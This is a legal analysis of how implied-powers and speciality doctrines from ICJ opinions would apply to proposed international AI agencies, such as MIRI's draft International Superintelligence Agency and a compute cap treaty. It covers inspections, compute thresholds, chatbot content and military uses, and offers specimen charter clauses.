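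The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has published a much longer text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) "to implement this Treaty and its provisions". The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The ISIA would have a conference of all members, a 15-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General, a structure borrowed from the OPCW. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council but no veto. The agency would monitor chips and chip factories, review training runs, classify research as controlled or banned, and inspect suspected sites. MIRI offers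 the text as an illustration by people who are "not well-versed in international law", so it would be unfair to treat every gap as a mistake.

Both drafts have successors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed AI agreements, lists a proposal by Miotti that sets the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the 2023 figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) replaced MIRI's global agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), those two governments would initially make up the Executive Council and decide everything by unanimous consensus. MIRI's older draft is a harder test of the legal doctrines, because any member of its agency can be outvoted.

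Governments have also produced a treaty of their own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organization's purpose is very broad. It is to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Its main functions are much more modest. RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists them as harmonizing technical standards, making systems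 interoperable and supporting open-source software. None of these involves inspecting anyone, so four of the five acts would be hard to justify under this agreement.

Confidence in the answers below is high where a strict judge like Hackworth and a more generous one would probably agree. It is medium where one reading is better but there is a serious argument against it.

### Compensation for an injured inspector

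Suppose that guards at a data centre beat an inspector who has come to check its chips. Neither treaty mentions compensation claims, gives its agency legal personality or grants immunities to the agency's staff, so the agency's power to claim compensation would have to be implied.

The reasoning of the 1949 opinion fits the ISIA well. Its inspectors could be permanently stationed in data centres and could arrive at a suspected secret site on a day's notice. The parties agree to accept continuous verification and to give inspectors access. If a party broke those promises and an inspector was hurt, the Executive Council could reprimand it or call for sanctions, but the treaty does not list compensation among the Council's remedies, so the ISIA would need a right to claim in order to recover its losses. It very likely would have that right for its own losses, such as medical bills and the cost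 of a replacement, since even Hackworth would have allowed such a claim.

Confidence is only medium that the agency could claim for the inspector's own losses. The inspector's government could usually claim for them, as Hackworth objected in 1949. But that government might be the inspected state or its ally, and an inspector who worried about this would be less independent. Most judges would probably follow the 1949 majority. The agency's field of work would not prevent the claim, since every organization has to look after its staff. The same answers hold for the compute cap agency, provided its charter gives it inspectors.

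A claim against a non-member would be harder to bring. The Court let the UN bring such claims partly because its founders represented the vast majority of states. The compute cap treaty would come into force after only two ratifications, and an agency with two members could hardly expect other states to recognize it automatically.

The superintelligence treaty lets parties, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, including military strikes on AI hardware. If one party bombed a data centre while an ISIA inspector was inside, and the strike met the treaty's conditions, the ISIA might have no breach of obligation on which to base a claim.

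The Director-General would presumably decide whether to bring a claim. Neither treaty names a tribunal to hear it, and the agency could not sue a state before the International Court of Justice, so the agency would have to negotiate with the state or persuade it to accept arbitration.

### Inspecting an undeclared data centre

The ISIA has an express power to "conduct challenge inspections of suspected sites" when it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. A majority of the Executive Council must approve, and the host state must then grant access within 24 hours. The ISIA may inspect any one party up to 20 times a year, a limit the Council can change by majority vote. Because these inspections are central to the agency's field, we can say with high confidence that it may carry them out against a party. A non-party need not grant access, because a treaty cannot bind a state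 that has not joined it.

A dispute could still arise over how the inspection happens. The inspected party must approve the inspectors, and a government with something to hide could reject every name. Judging by the 1950 opinions on the peace treaties, a court would probably find an implied duty to approve some qualified people, since otherwise one party could make the procedure useless. But it would probably not let the ISIA send a team without approval, just as the Court refused to let a commission of three proceed with two members.

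In the compute cap treaty, by contrast, parties agree to report the "amount and locations" of large concentrations of advanced hardware and recognize that this system must make it possible to detect secret facilities. An advocate of implied powers could argue that nobody can detect a secret facility without a right to look for it, and cite the IAEA's failure in Iraq.

The argument depends partly on the size of the data centre. MIRI says in its commentary that centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips are hard to hide because of their buildings and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find centres with about 10,000. Centres with fewer than a hundred chips may be quite difficult to detect. An agency could therefore locate many large sites without entering them, but it would usually need to go inside to learn what the chips were doing.

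In any case, the treaty's text contradicts the argument that the agency's purpose implies a duty to admit inspectors. Under Article V, the parties recognize the need for a protocol "allowing for investigation by independent evaluators within their borders" and promise to negotiate one. They would have no reason to do so if that duty already existed. The agency could ask questions, study satellite images and publish its suspicions, but it could not demand entry until states accepted the protocol. Confidence in this conclusion is high because both the silence argument and the rule against implying new duties for members support it.

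Whether an inspection goes ahead also depends on who decides. Under the compute cap treaty, a refusal would lead to consultation between the parties and then to peaceful means "of the parties' choice", which may produce no decision. At the ISIA, the inspected state would have to accept a majority vote. Under the 2025 successor, the unanimity requirement appears to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own site, even though the power to inspect is just as express.

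### Lowering a compute threshold

Suppose the agency wants to cut the limit on training from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. MIRI estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the higher limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The change would therefore extend the ban from large companies to many small laboratories.

The ISIA has an express power to change the thresholds, which its Technical Secretariat exercises through a procedure that involves the Executive Council. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can make a change at once, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and, if that fails, decides by a majority of those present and voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to impose a new limit on every party, including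 a permanent member of the Security Council that voted against it. States accepted this procedure when they joined, so the change does not depend on any implied power to bind them. Confidence in this analysis is high.

The express power still has limits. A Director-General who reissued the same emergency change every thirty days would deprive the Council of its role, and a court would probably object for the same reason that the ICJ refused in 1950 to let the General Assembly admit members alone. A very low threshold might also fall outside the treaty's purpose. MIRI concedes that its definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. If the ISIA set a limit that banned training a spellchecker, it would be using a power over superintelligence to control ordinary software. The treaty also requires a formal amendment for "fundamental revisions to the purposes" of its articles.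 Every party must accept an amendment, although silence can count as acceptance if the Council recommends the amendment.

MIRI suggests that a real treaty might leave details such as the thresholds out of its main text. But under the draft, the Conference of the Parties revises annexes on the Council's recommendation. Unless the drafters changed that rule, moving the thresholds to an annex would give every member a vote on them and might remove the emergency power.

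The compute cap agency would also have written authority if its charter repeated Article VI. But Articles III and X require the parties to meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold and discuss changes to both thresholds, and Scholefield and colleagues refer to these meetings when describing the treaty's revision process. An objecting state could argue that only the parties together may change the thresholds. Under the better reading, the conference reviews the thresholds and the agency adjusts them, which gives effect to every provision. Article II also provides that the thresholds "will start at" the given figures, which suggests that the parties expected changes without a new treaty. Confidence in this conclusion is medium.

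The agency may raise (in the treaty's word, "lift") the Moratorium Threshold if it has compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, but the treaty sets no such condition for lowering it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that authors have paid little attention to how such limits should end. He recommends that the limits last for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing them. That organization's charter would need to be particularly clear, because companies with money at stake would press the organization to find the conditions satisfied.

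### Regulating what chatbots may say

Neither treaty gives its agency an express power over the content of chatbots' answers, so a general code on false election claims or medical advice would need some other basis.

The ISIA almost certainly has no implied power to adopt a general code, because such a code would fall outside its field. A chatbot that spreads lies about a candidate may do real harm, but states would have created the agency to prevent a different kind of harm. MIRI intends existing services such as ChatGPT to keep running under supervision, and the preamble refers to preserving access to the benefits of AI. The ISIA can restrict how chips operate, for example by limiting the connections between them, but only to verify that nobody is using them for prohibited work.

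The ISIA might have authority over one kind of content. The treaty forbids parties from assisting or sharing banned AI research, including by "teaching" and "publishing". This could cover a state-run chatbot that explained a banned training method. For a private chatbot, the ISIA would have to argue that the state's duty to prevent banned research includes stopping the chatbot from spreading it. This argument is reasonable but less certain than the one for a state-run chatbot.

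A determined Director-General might try to use another power, the power to deny training runs, as leverage. Parties must report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. The commentary describes this as reporting without a need for approval, but the treaty lets the ISIA deny a run when it does not get enough access to data, and treats thirty days without a response as approval. If the ISIA refused a run because the future chatbot would discuss politics, it would be using a safety check to regulate speech. The treaty's wording on discretion gives little support for such a refusal, because it concerns access to data.

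Under the compute cap treaty, the answer depends on how much compute was used to train the chatbot. Parties must prohibit even the possession and use of systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to MIRI, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that figure by mid-2025. The agency could check that a state had banned these models entirely, but it could not tell the state what a smaller, permitted chatbot should say. This follows from the treaty's purpose of stopping people from building systems that might cause a catastrophe.

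For systems between the two thresholds, states must require developers and users to follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The treaty's examples include rules that protect safety and fundamental rights. Each state writes these rules, and the agency may verify that it has done so. If a government let companies offer chatbots that would help anyone make a nerve agent, the agency could report that the government had not required appropriate safeguards.

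The agency could use this to expand its role over time. To verify whether safeguards are appropriate, it would have to interpret the word "appropriate", and after twenty annual reports its interpretation might look like a code. The ILO's Committee of Experts developed its reading of the right to strike in much the same way. The agency would still have no power to issue binding rules on speech, but confidence in this conclusion is medium because checking a state's rules could become hard to distinguish from writing them.

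### Declaring a military use of AI unlawful

The answer depends on which law the agency applies. Suppose an air force trains a targeting model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither treaty exempts armed forces, and the compute cap treaty refers expressly to "civilian or military" systems. Training the model would therefore break either treaty, whatever the air force planned to do with it.

The ISIA's Executive Council has express authority to find that a state has violated the treaty. If it "determines there was a Treaty violation", it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Any unauthorized development above the limits also counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state could not defend an air force project by saying it was only meant to produce a better targeting system. Confidence in this reading is high.

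Suppose the air force uses a small, permitted model to choose targets, and critics say the attacks violate the law of armed conflict. The superintelligence treaty does not forbid this use, and the ISIA would monitor the same chips in the same way whether or not the attacks were lawful. This is very close to the WHO's position in 1996. The ISIA very probably could not declare the attacks unlawful.

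The treaty does give the Council one power to judge the use of force. After a Protective Action, the Council must review whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. A body of AI regulators could find that a missile strike complied with the treaty. But obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those under any other treaty, so that finding could not make the strike lawful if the Charter prohibited it.

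The compute cap agency has weaker powers over a potentially wider field. It could probably find that a state's military system exceeded the Moratorium Threshold, because an agency responsible for verifying compliance and ensuring enforcement must be able to report a breach. Confidence is medium, because a state could answer that verification means only collecting facts and that Article V makes the parties responsible for enforcement. Russia made a similar argument about the OPCW. Under the treaty, states are also to report suspected development or use of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, which suggests that the drafters did not expect the agency's findings to be final.

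The treaty's wider scope comes from Article II, which requires states to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", for military as well as civilian purposes. Elsewhere the treaty counts any system that poses "severe global or national security risks" as dangerous. A government threatened by its neighbour's swarm of armed drones could argue that the drones fit this description exactly. The neighbour would reply that "other forms" means systems comparable to the human-level and superhuman AI listed just before it. The neighbour's argument is stronger, since almost any effective weapon poses a severe risk to some country's security. This dispute could hardly arise under the ISIA's treaty, because its definition of superintelligence is much narrower.

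### Why the answers differ

| Act | Compute cap agency | ISIA | Who decides first at the ISIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim compensation for an injured inspector | Yes, by implication. High confidence for the agency's losses, medium for the inspector's | Yes, by implication. High confidence for the agency's losses, medium for the inspector's | Director-General |
| Inspect an undeclared data centre | No, until states accept a protocol. High confidence | Yes, expressly, in the territory of a party. High confidence | Executive Council |
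| Lower a compute threshold | Yes, if the charter repeats Article VI. Medium confidence | Yes, expressly. High confidence | Director-General in an emergency, otherwise the Executive Council |
| Regulate what deployed chatbots may say | No, but it may check whether states require safeguards. Medium confidence | No general power, with a possible exception for banned research. High confidence on the general power | Research Controls division, for the possible exception |
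| Declare a military use of AI unlawful | Probably yes for a breach of the treaty, no for the law of war. Medium confidence | Yes for a breach of the treaty, no for the law of war. High confidence | Executive Council |

The compensation claim easily passes the tests because it supports the agency's existing work. It adds no new subject to the mandate, and it enforces promises that states have already made. The argument for it would be much the same whether the agency's inspectors examined chips, reactors or fishing boats.

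A treaty must clearly grant the powers to inspect and to set thresholds, because inspections and thresholds impose duties on states. The ISIA and the agency under the compute cap treaty have nearly the same need to enter a secret data centre, but only the ISIA may do so. Need can justify an implied means of carrying out a task, but the parties to the compute cap treaty expressly deferred the question of access. Once states have agreed to let an agency change their duties, as they do with the ISIA's thresholds, the remaining questions are what procedure the agency must follow and how far it may go.

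Whether either agency could take up chatbots or military systems depends mostly on how its treaty describes the harm. The ISIA has strong powers, but they concern one carefully defined danger. The compute cap agency has few powers, but phrases such as "appropriate regulations" and "highly dangerous" give it more subjects to discuss. A government that feared an overbearing agency would therefore be less certain what the compute cap agency could eventually take up, though it might at first find the ISIA's longer treaty more alarming.

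### How far the 1996 opinion would reach

The WHO's defeat does not mean that an AI agency would have to keep to technical matters and avoid military ones, though this is an inference about how a court would treat an agency that does not yet exist.

The Court relied partly on the WHO's place in the UN system, which reserves disarmament and the use of force for the UN itself. Neither draft makes its AI agency a UN specialized agency. The OPCW is not one either, and it has identified the perpetrators of chemical attacks. The agreement signed in Shanghai describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an "independent" intergovernmental body, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. To use the Court's argument about the UN system against any of these bodies, a state would first have to show that the system applied to that body.

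An agency created through the UN could be in a different position. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister called for institutions to set AI safeguards and standards. If such a convention led to a specialized agency, with an agreement dividing its work from the UN's, the 1996 reasoning would apply almost unchanged. But a convention negotiated at the UN can also create an independent organization, so the place of negotiation would not determine whether that reasoning applies.

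The Security Council would still matter if the agency were independent, because an interpreter has to consider other rules that bind the parties, including the UN Charter. The superintelligence treaty also lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that should normally precede a Protective Action. A judge could reasonably infer that the drafters wanted the Council to keep the leading role in security. But the Council's primary role is not exclusive, so the inference is a better reason to limit what the agency does about a military violation than to stop it from finding one.

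The Court's other ground, the lack of a sufficient connection with the WHO's functions, may help an AI agency. The WHO would have treated the victims of a nuclear attack the same way whether or not the attack was legal. The ISIA could not do its job without deciding whether an army's training run exceeded the limit, because that determines whether the run must stop. The principle of speciality does not require the purposes to which it holds an organization to be civilian. Judge Koroma had to argue that the WHO's task included prevention by legal means, whereas both AI drafts include prevention in their text. The preamble of the compute cap treaty refers to measures "to safeguard international peace and security", and the parties to MIRI's treaty affirm the need to prevent superintelligence.

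Under the 1996 opinion, the ISIA still could not justify rulings on police surveillance, autonomous weapons or election propaganda unless the activity made superintelligence more likely. The hardest cases would come from a clause that allows the ISIA's own activities to "elaborate" and modify the scope of dangerous AI activities. Adding a newly discovered training method would fit the clause's purpose, but if the ISIA added facial recognition, it would be claiming a new field, and an objecting state could cite the opinion with some confidence.

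The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai resembles the WHO more closely than either draft agency does. Its purpose is so broad that almost any bad use of AI would conflict with it, but its main functions concern standards, interoperability and open-source software. The Court measured the WHO's request against its listed functions, not just its objective. On that approach, the organization could study how armies use AI and perhaps propose technical standards, but it would struggle to show that any of its tasks required a ruling on whether a particular use was lawful.

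A state that wanted to rely on the opinion would also need a forum to hear its argument. Neither draft lets the agency or an outvoted member take a dispute about the agency's powers to the Court. MIRI notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to refer disputes to the Court, but MIRI's own treaty leaves them to the Executive Council. A member that accused the ISIA of acting outside its field would therefore have to persuade a majority of the governments on the Council, some of which might have voted for the disputed act.

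## Drafting the powers clauses of an AI agency

A charter can answer many of the questions that courts otherwise answer by inference, but its drafters then have to predict what the agency will need. If the charter is too loose, an agency that states created to watch a few very large training runs could end up supervising AI in general, which by then may mean much of the economy. If it is too tight, the agency might be unable to act when developers build dangerous systems by a method nobody had thought of when governments signed. The specimen clauses below are for an agency that enforces a limit on training powerful models. A real text would also need definitions and procedural rules.

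### The purpose clause

The implied powers doctrine and the principle of speciality both depend on the clause that states the agency's purpose. A lawyer arguing for an implied power has to connect it to the work that states gave the agency, and a lawyer objecting that an act lies outside the agency's field has to say what that field is. A vague purpose therefore makes it easier to argue for an implied power and harder to argue that an act is outside the agency's field.

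Existing charters vary widely in how broadly they define an organization's purpose. The IAEA's task is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", which covers almost any civilian nuclear project. The International Seabed Authority, created by the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, has a much narrower purpose. According to the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, states use it to "organize and control activities in the Area". The Area is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the activities are exploring for and extracting minerals. Overfishing in the water above is plainly outside the Authority's purpose, even though it may do more harm than mining.

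An AI agency's field can't be defined by place, as the seabed can, because AI runs wherever there are chips. Drafters therefore have to define it by naming a danger, and governments may not agree on one. Finke lists several reasons why governments might want to limit AI, including systems that act on their own, the failure of military deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment. Leaving the reason open would let governments with different fears sign the same text, but each could later hold the agency to the reason it had in mind. An agency responsible for unemployment would have some grounds to claim a say in how almost every firm uses AI.

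Miotti's treaty wants its agency's research to ensure that powerful AI is "only ever developed for the benefit of the whole of humanity". That is harmless as an aim for researchers. As a purpose clause, it could support rules on prices, access and working conditions. A narrow clause might read:

> The purpose of the Agency is to verify that Parties observe the limits in this Treaty, so that AI systems do not escape human control or help anyone cause mass deaths.

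The first half of the clause names a task and the second half names a danger, and any act of the agency has to fit both. Job losses and election lies are therefore outside the agency's field, as is AI that helps a small group seize power without killing many people. Governments that worry about such a seizure of power should name it in the clause before they sign. The phrase "safe and beneficial AI" would cover it, but is so broad that it would also cover nearly everything else.

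The preamble needs to be drafted as carefully as the purpose clause. In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice relied largely on a preamble to determine the ILO's field of competence, so a broad preamble can extend an agency's competence beyond what a narrow purpose clause was meant to allow.

### The list of functions

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the Seabed Authority a closed list of powers and functions, which "shall be those expressly conferred upon it". A closed list can still be long. The Authority's Council alone has 26 lettered tasks, the last of which is to set up a system for directing inspectors. If a matter is within the Authority's competence but not assigned to any organ, the Assembly decides which organ should handle it.

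The Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025), a treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics, leaves the list of its staff's functions open. The Conference of the Parties, where every party has a vote, can add to the functions in the text. This is convenient, but a government that ratifies such a treaty cannot tell from the text what the staff will be doing in ten years.

The list of functions matters even when the charter also states a broad objective, as the WHO found in 1996 when the International Court of Justice declined its request for an advisory opinion. A closed list makes it harder to defend a new function, but it does not fix the meaning of the words in it. If the list includes "evaluating" models, staff can interpret that word to cover many activities.

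The most likely drafting failure is an oversight, such as listing inspections but not saying whether the agency may run a testing laboratory. The IAEA's 1956 Statute addresses the equivalent problem with an explicit necessity test. The IAEA may acquire facilities useful for its authorized functions only if the facilities otherwise available to it are inadequate or offered on unsatisfactory terms. A similar clause would settle most of the argument about an AI agency's laboratory.

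For an AI agency, the list could be closed to the staff and open to the members:

> The Agency shall (a) check reports of training runs; (b) inspect data centres under Article 9; (c) test models above the reporting limit, in its own laboratory if those available to it are inadequate; and (d) report breaches to the Council. The Conference may, by a three-quarters majority, add a function that serves the purpose in Article 1. An added function imposes no duty on a Party that has not accepted it.

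The last sentence separates studying a new subject from regulating it. If a new training method appeared, the Conference could have the staff investigate it within weeks, but it would need each government's consent before inspectors could demand records about it.

### A general power to take necessary action

Drafters add a general clause because they fear they have forgotten something. The WHO's request failed in 1996 despite its clause on "all necessary action", and an AI agency should not expect a similar clause to help it more in court. But most disputes never reach a court, and in those a director can cite the clause at budget meetings to support a claim to a power. A general clause therefore gives the agency little legal security for the powers it needs, while doing little to protect governments that fear those powers.

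The European Union's treaties contain a better model. If the EU needs a power to attain one of its objectives and the treaties have not provided it, the member governments may grant it by unanimous vote, with the European Parliament's consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1996 that an earlier version of this clause could not be used to amend the treaties in substance. But the EU has only 27 members. In an agency with a hundred or more, a unanimity rule would make the clause almost useless.

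A large agency could replace unanimity with a high majority and a time limit:

> If the Agency cannot perform a function in Article 3 because this Treaty gives it no power to do so, the Conference may grant that power for two years by a three-quarters majority, and may renew it once. The grant imposes no duty on a Party that has not accepted it.

This clause refers to a function, whereas the WHO's refers to the organization's whole objective. It also requires a vote, so there is a record of who thought the power necessary and why. Four years should be long enough to negotiate an amendment if the power turns out to be worth keeping. If members cannot agree on one by then, the agency loses a power it may have come to rely on.

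### An incidental powers clause

Some unwritten powers are minor enough that an agency can use them without a vote. Article 157(2) of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the International Seabed Authority incidental powers that meet four conditions. They must be consistent with the convention, implicit in the Authority's express powers and functions, necessary for exercising them, and related to activities in the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. States rewrote much of the seabed mining regime in a 1994 agreement but repeated the sentence granting these powers almost word for word.

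The clause is a little wider than Hackworth's test, because an incidental power may serve a function as well as an express power. It is stricter than the American formula that Nishitani reports from the staff tribunal case. That formula referred to objectives, which can justify far more powers than functions can. If the AI agency has to check reports of training runs, buying satellite photographs of data centres is arguably implicit in that function. Training national regulators might serve the agency's objective, but it is not part of checking reports.

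The 1949 test would probably no longer apply to an agency with such a clause, because the test is used to infer what the members must have intended, and here they have stated it. A wide version, such as "all powers necessary for its purposes", would leave the courts to decide which powers the agency has, with little guidance from the text.

Copying Article 157(2) by itself would be a mistake. The Law of the Sea Convention deals with the Authority's legal personality and immunities in other articles, and neither of the AI drafts does. Under the strict words alone, it would be unclear whether the agency could insure its inspectors or claim compensation when someone injured them. Courts have been generous about such internal matters, and drafters can afford to be generous too:

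> 1. The Agency may do whatever it reasonably needs to do to employ and protect its staff, hold property, make contracts and bring claims.
>
> 2. Otherwise it has only those unwritten powers that are implicit in, and necessary for, a function in Article 3.
>
> 3. No unwritten power may impose a duty on a Party or allow anyone to enter its territory.
>
> 4. An organ that relies on paragraph 2 shall publish its reasons and explain why its written powers are not enough.

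The fourth paragraph imposes little burden and may do the most good, because the other members can dispute a published explanation even if no court ever reviews the decision.

### Express exclusions

Article 22(2) of the WHO's Pandemic Agreement is the best recent example of an exclusion. It provides that nothing in the agreement "shall be interpreted as" giving the WHO's staff, including the Director-General, authority to order or alter any party's national law or policies, or to require governments to take specific actions such as imposing travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The WHO's critics accuse it of seeking these powers.

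An express exclusion binds an organization more firmly than silence does. Silence leaves room for an implied power, but necessity cannot justify a power that the text denies. An exclusion also makes it easier to overcome the presumption that an organ's act is valid, because an objector can cite the text instead of arguing about the limits of the organization's purpose. Organizations seem to respect the difference in practice. Arsanjani found that they read general wording broadly but have been cautious with provisions that specifically limit their competence.

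Exclusions are still not absolute, since the Security Council's practice on abstentions changed the effect of a rule that had looked clear. But that change took decades and the agreement of nearly everyone, whereas a majority may need only one meeting to settle a question the treaty leaves open.

The WHO's clause, Article 22(2), has a gap. It names the staff and the Director-General but not the Conference of the Parties, which takes the decisions "necessary to promote" the agreement's effective implementation. The Conference would still need a legal basis to order a lockdown, and nothing in the agreement obviously provides one. But a government worried about such an order could rely only on the ordinary doctrines governing the powers of international organizations.

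Nobody has tested the clause, because the agreement is not in force. States cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for the annex, and the agreement will then need 60 ratifications.

A clause that only affirms sovereignty limits an agency much less. The IAEA must observe "the sovereign rights of States", but this duty is subject to the rest of the Statute and to the agency's agreements with governments. A state therefore cannot rely on the duty to refuse inspections that its safeguards agreement allows. Miotti's treaty preserves each state's right to adopt its own regulations, which protects national law without reducing the agency's powers.

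Exclusions are also risky because they are firm. Suppose nervous governments wrote that the agency "has no authority over models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP". If developers later learned to build dangerous models with a tenth of that, no reading of the purpose clause would give the agency authority over them. It would have to wait for an amendment, which any state with such a project would have reason to delay. An exclusion for chatbots' answers would cause a similar problem if AI agents began passing banned training methods to one another in their messages.

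Drafters should therefore exclude kinds of authority that governments would want to withhold whatever the technology looked like, and avoid excluding technologies, sizes or methods:

> Nothing in this Treaty authorizes any organ of the Agency to prescribe a Party's laws, to regulate lawful speech, or to judge whether a military operation is lawful. This does not limit the Agency's power to find that a Party has broken Article 2. Omitting a subject from this list does not grant the Agency power over it.

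The words "any organ" close the gap in the WHO's clause. The second sentence keeps an army's oversized training run within the agency's powers, and the third deals with the argument that the drafters allowed whatever they did not forbid.

### The link to the United Nations

An AI agency could become a specialized agency, or stay independent and sign a looser agreement with the UN. As a specialized agency, it would have a settled place in the UN system and a familiar route to the International Court of Justice. But the argument about the UN system that helped defeat the WHO's request to the Court would also apply to it. The UN Charter describes specialized agencies as working in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields, and that description doesn't easily fit a body that inspects military data centres.

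The IAEA is an example of an independent agency that keeps a link to the UN. It reports every year to the General Assembly and, when appropriate, to the Security Council. If its work raises a question within the Council's competence, it must notify the Council, and it "may also take the measures open to it under this Statute". Those last words matter most, because without them a state under investigation could argue that notifying the Council had ended the agency's role. In 2018, Russia argued that the OPCW was encroaching on the Council's powers. A similar sentence in the chemical weapons convention would have left less room for that argument.

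For an AI agency, the equivalent could be:

> The Agency is independent of the United Nations. It shall report each year to the General Assembly and shall notify the Security Council of any breach that may endanger international peace. Notification does not suspend the Agency's powers.

Governments that want the Council to lead will object, and the permanent members have an obvious reason to. They could ask for a provision that lets the Council suspend an inspection by resolution. The agency could then act unless the Council agreed to stop it, so a single veto could not block an inspection.

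An independent agency also has to secure the right to request advisory opinions. The General Assembly has authorized the IAEA to request them, although the IAEA is not formally a specialized agency. The AI agency's founders should ask for the same authorization at the start, because the next clause depends on it.

### Disputes over powers

Most existing procedures depend on the majority's cooperation. Under the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, only disputes between parties can go to arbitration, and only if those parties agree in writing, so a government with a complaint about the WHO itself has no procedure to use.

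The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea protects minorities of member states unusually well. If a quarter of the Seabed Authority's members doubt that a proposal before the Assembly conforms to the convention, they can force the Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Assembly must then postpone its vote until it receives the opinion. Under another article, a single state may bring a case against the Authority for exceeding its jurisdiction.

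The remedy is weaker once the Authority has adopted a rule. IMOA's *Section 5. Settlement of Disputes and Advisory Opinions* reproduces Article 189, which forbids the Chamber to substitute its discretion for the Authority's. ITLOS explains that the Chamber cannot rule on whether the Authority's rules conform to the convention or declare them invalid. It can consider how a rule applies in an individual case, but the rule remains in force. A clause that refers disputes to a court can therefore appear to offer broad review without letting the court strike down a rule.

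A quarter is also a high threshold. In 2018, 24 governments voted against giving the OPCW's staff the task of attribution, about an eighth of the members. The 40 that opposed the WHO's request in 1993 were short of a quarter too. Either group could have used a procedure that required a tenth:

> If one tenth of the Parties claim that a decision exceeds the Agency's powers, the Council shall request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The decision remains in force until the Court gives its opinion, which the Agency and all Parties shall accept as decisive.

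Members may agree beforehand to treat an advisory opinion as binding. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities uses this device.

The clause keeps access narrow because a determined minority could otherwise challenge every decision. The ILO waited two and a half years for its opinion on strikes, and suspending an AI agency's inspection for that long would have much the same effect as cancelling it. The decision therefore stays in force during a challenge, although an objecting state may then have to open a data centre to inspectors before it learns that it was not obliged to. A single state with a serious complaint still needs the support of other states to bring a challenge. Drafters who find that unfair could let any party apply alone and have a small panel of jurists reject hopeless claims within a month.

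### Amendment, review and expiry

The harder a charter is to amend, the more an organization has to rely on its other clauses. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its Board of Governors, but a quarter of a century later too few had accepted it for it to come into force.

An amendment to the IAEA's Statute binds every member once it comes into force, but a member unwilling to accept it may leave. An amendment to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement binds only the parties that accept it, so after a few amendments different governments may have different duties. That is tolerable for a treaty about vaccines but would be much worse for a limit on AI training, since a government that declined a stricter limit would probably be one with a project to protect.

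It is easy to promise a review in a treaty, but a review that ends without agreement changes nothing. The IAEA's founders put a general review on the agenda of its fifth annual conference, and the Pandemic Agreement provides for one every five years. Some drafters prefer an expiry date because it forces a decision. Finke thinks a fixed term is simple and easy to verify but sees two problems. Developers who expect the limit to end will use the last months to prepare for a rush, and everyone with money at stake will know when to apply pressure.

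It seems better to let the agency's additions expire than the agency itself:

> A function that the Conference has added lapses after five years unless the Conference renews it by a two-thirds majority. Amendments bind all Parties once two thirds have accepted them. A Party may withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Growth then needs repeated approval, while the original tasks continue without it. The four months come from Finke, who bases them on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a state outside the treaty began building one, the parties would have about that long to respond. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties, and a major power that withdrew on that notice could end the whole arrangement before its next annual meeting. But if the charter said nothing about withdrawal, the members might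 face the same confusion the WHO faced over Argentina's withdrawal.

### Technical thresholds

Numerical thresholds are the hardest part of the charter to draft because they are its most precise terms and the first to go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023 the US government chose 10²⁶ FLOP for a reporting rule that it has since revoked. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the time, and the government presumably expected the strongest models to reach the threshold as they improved.

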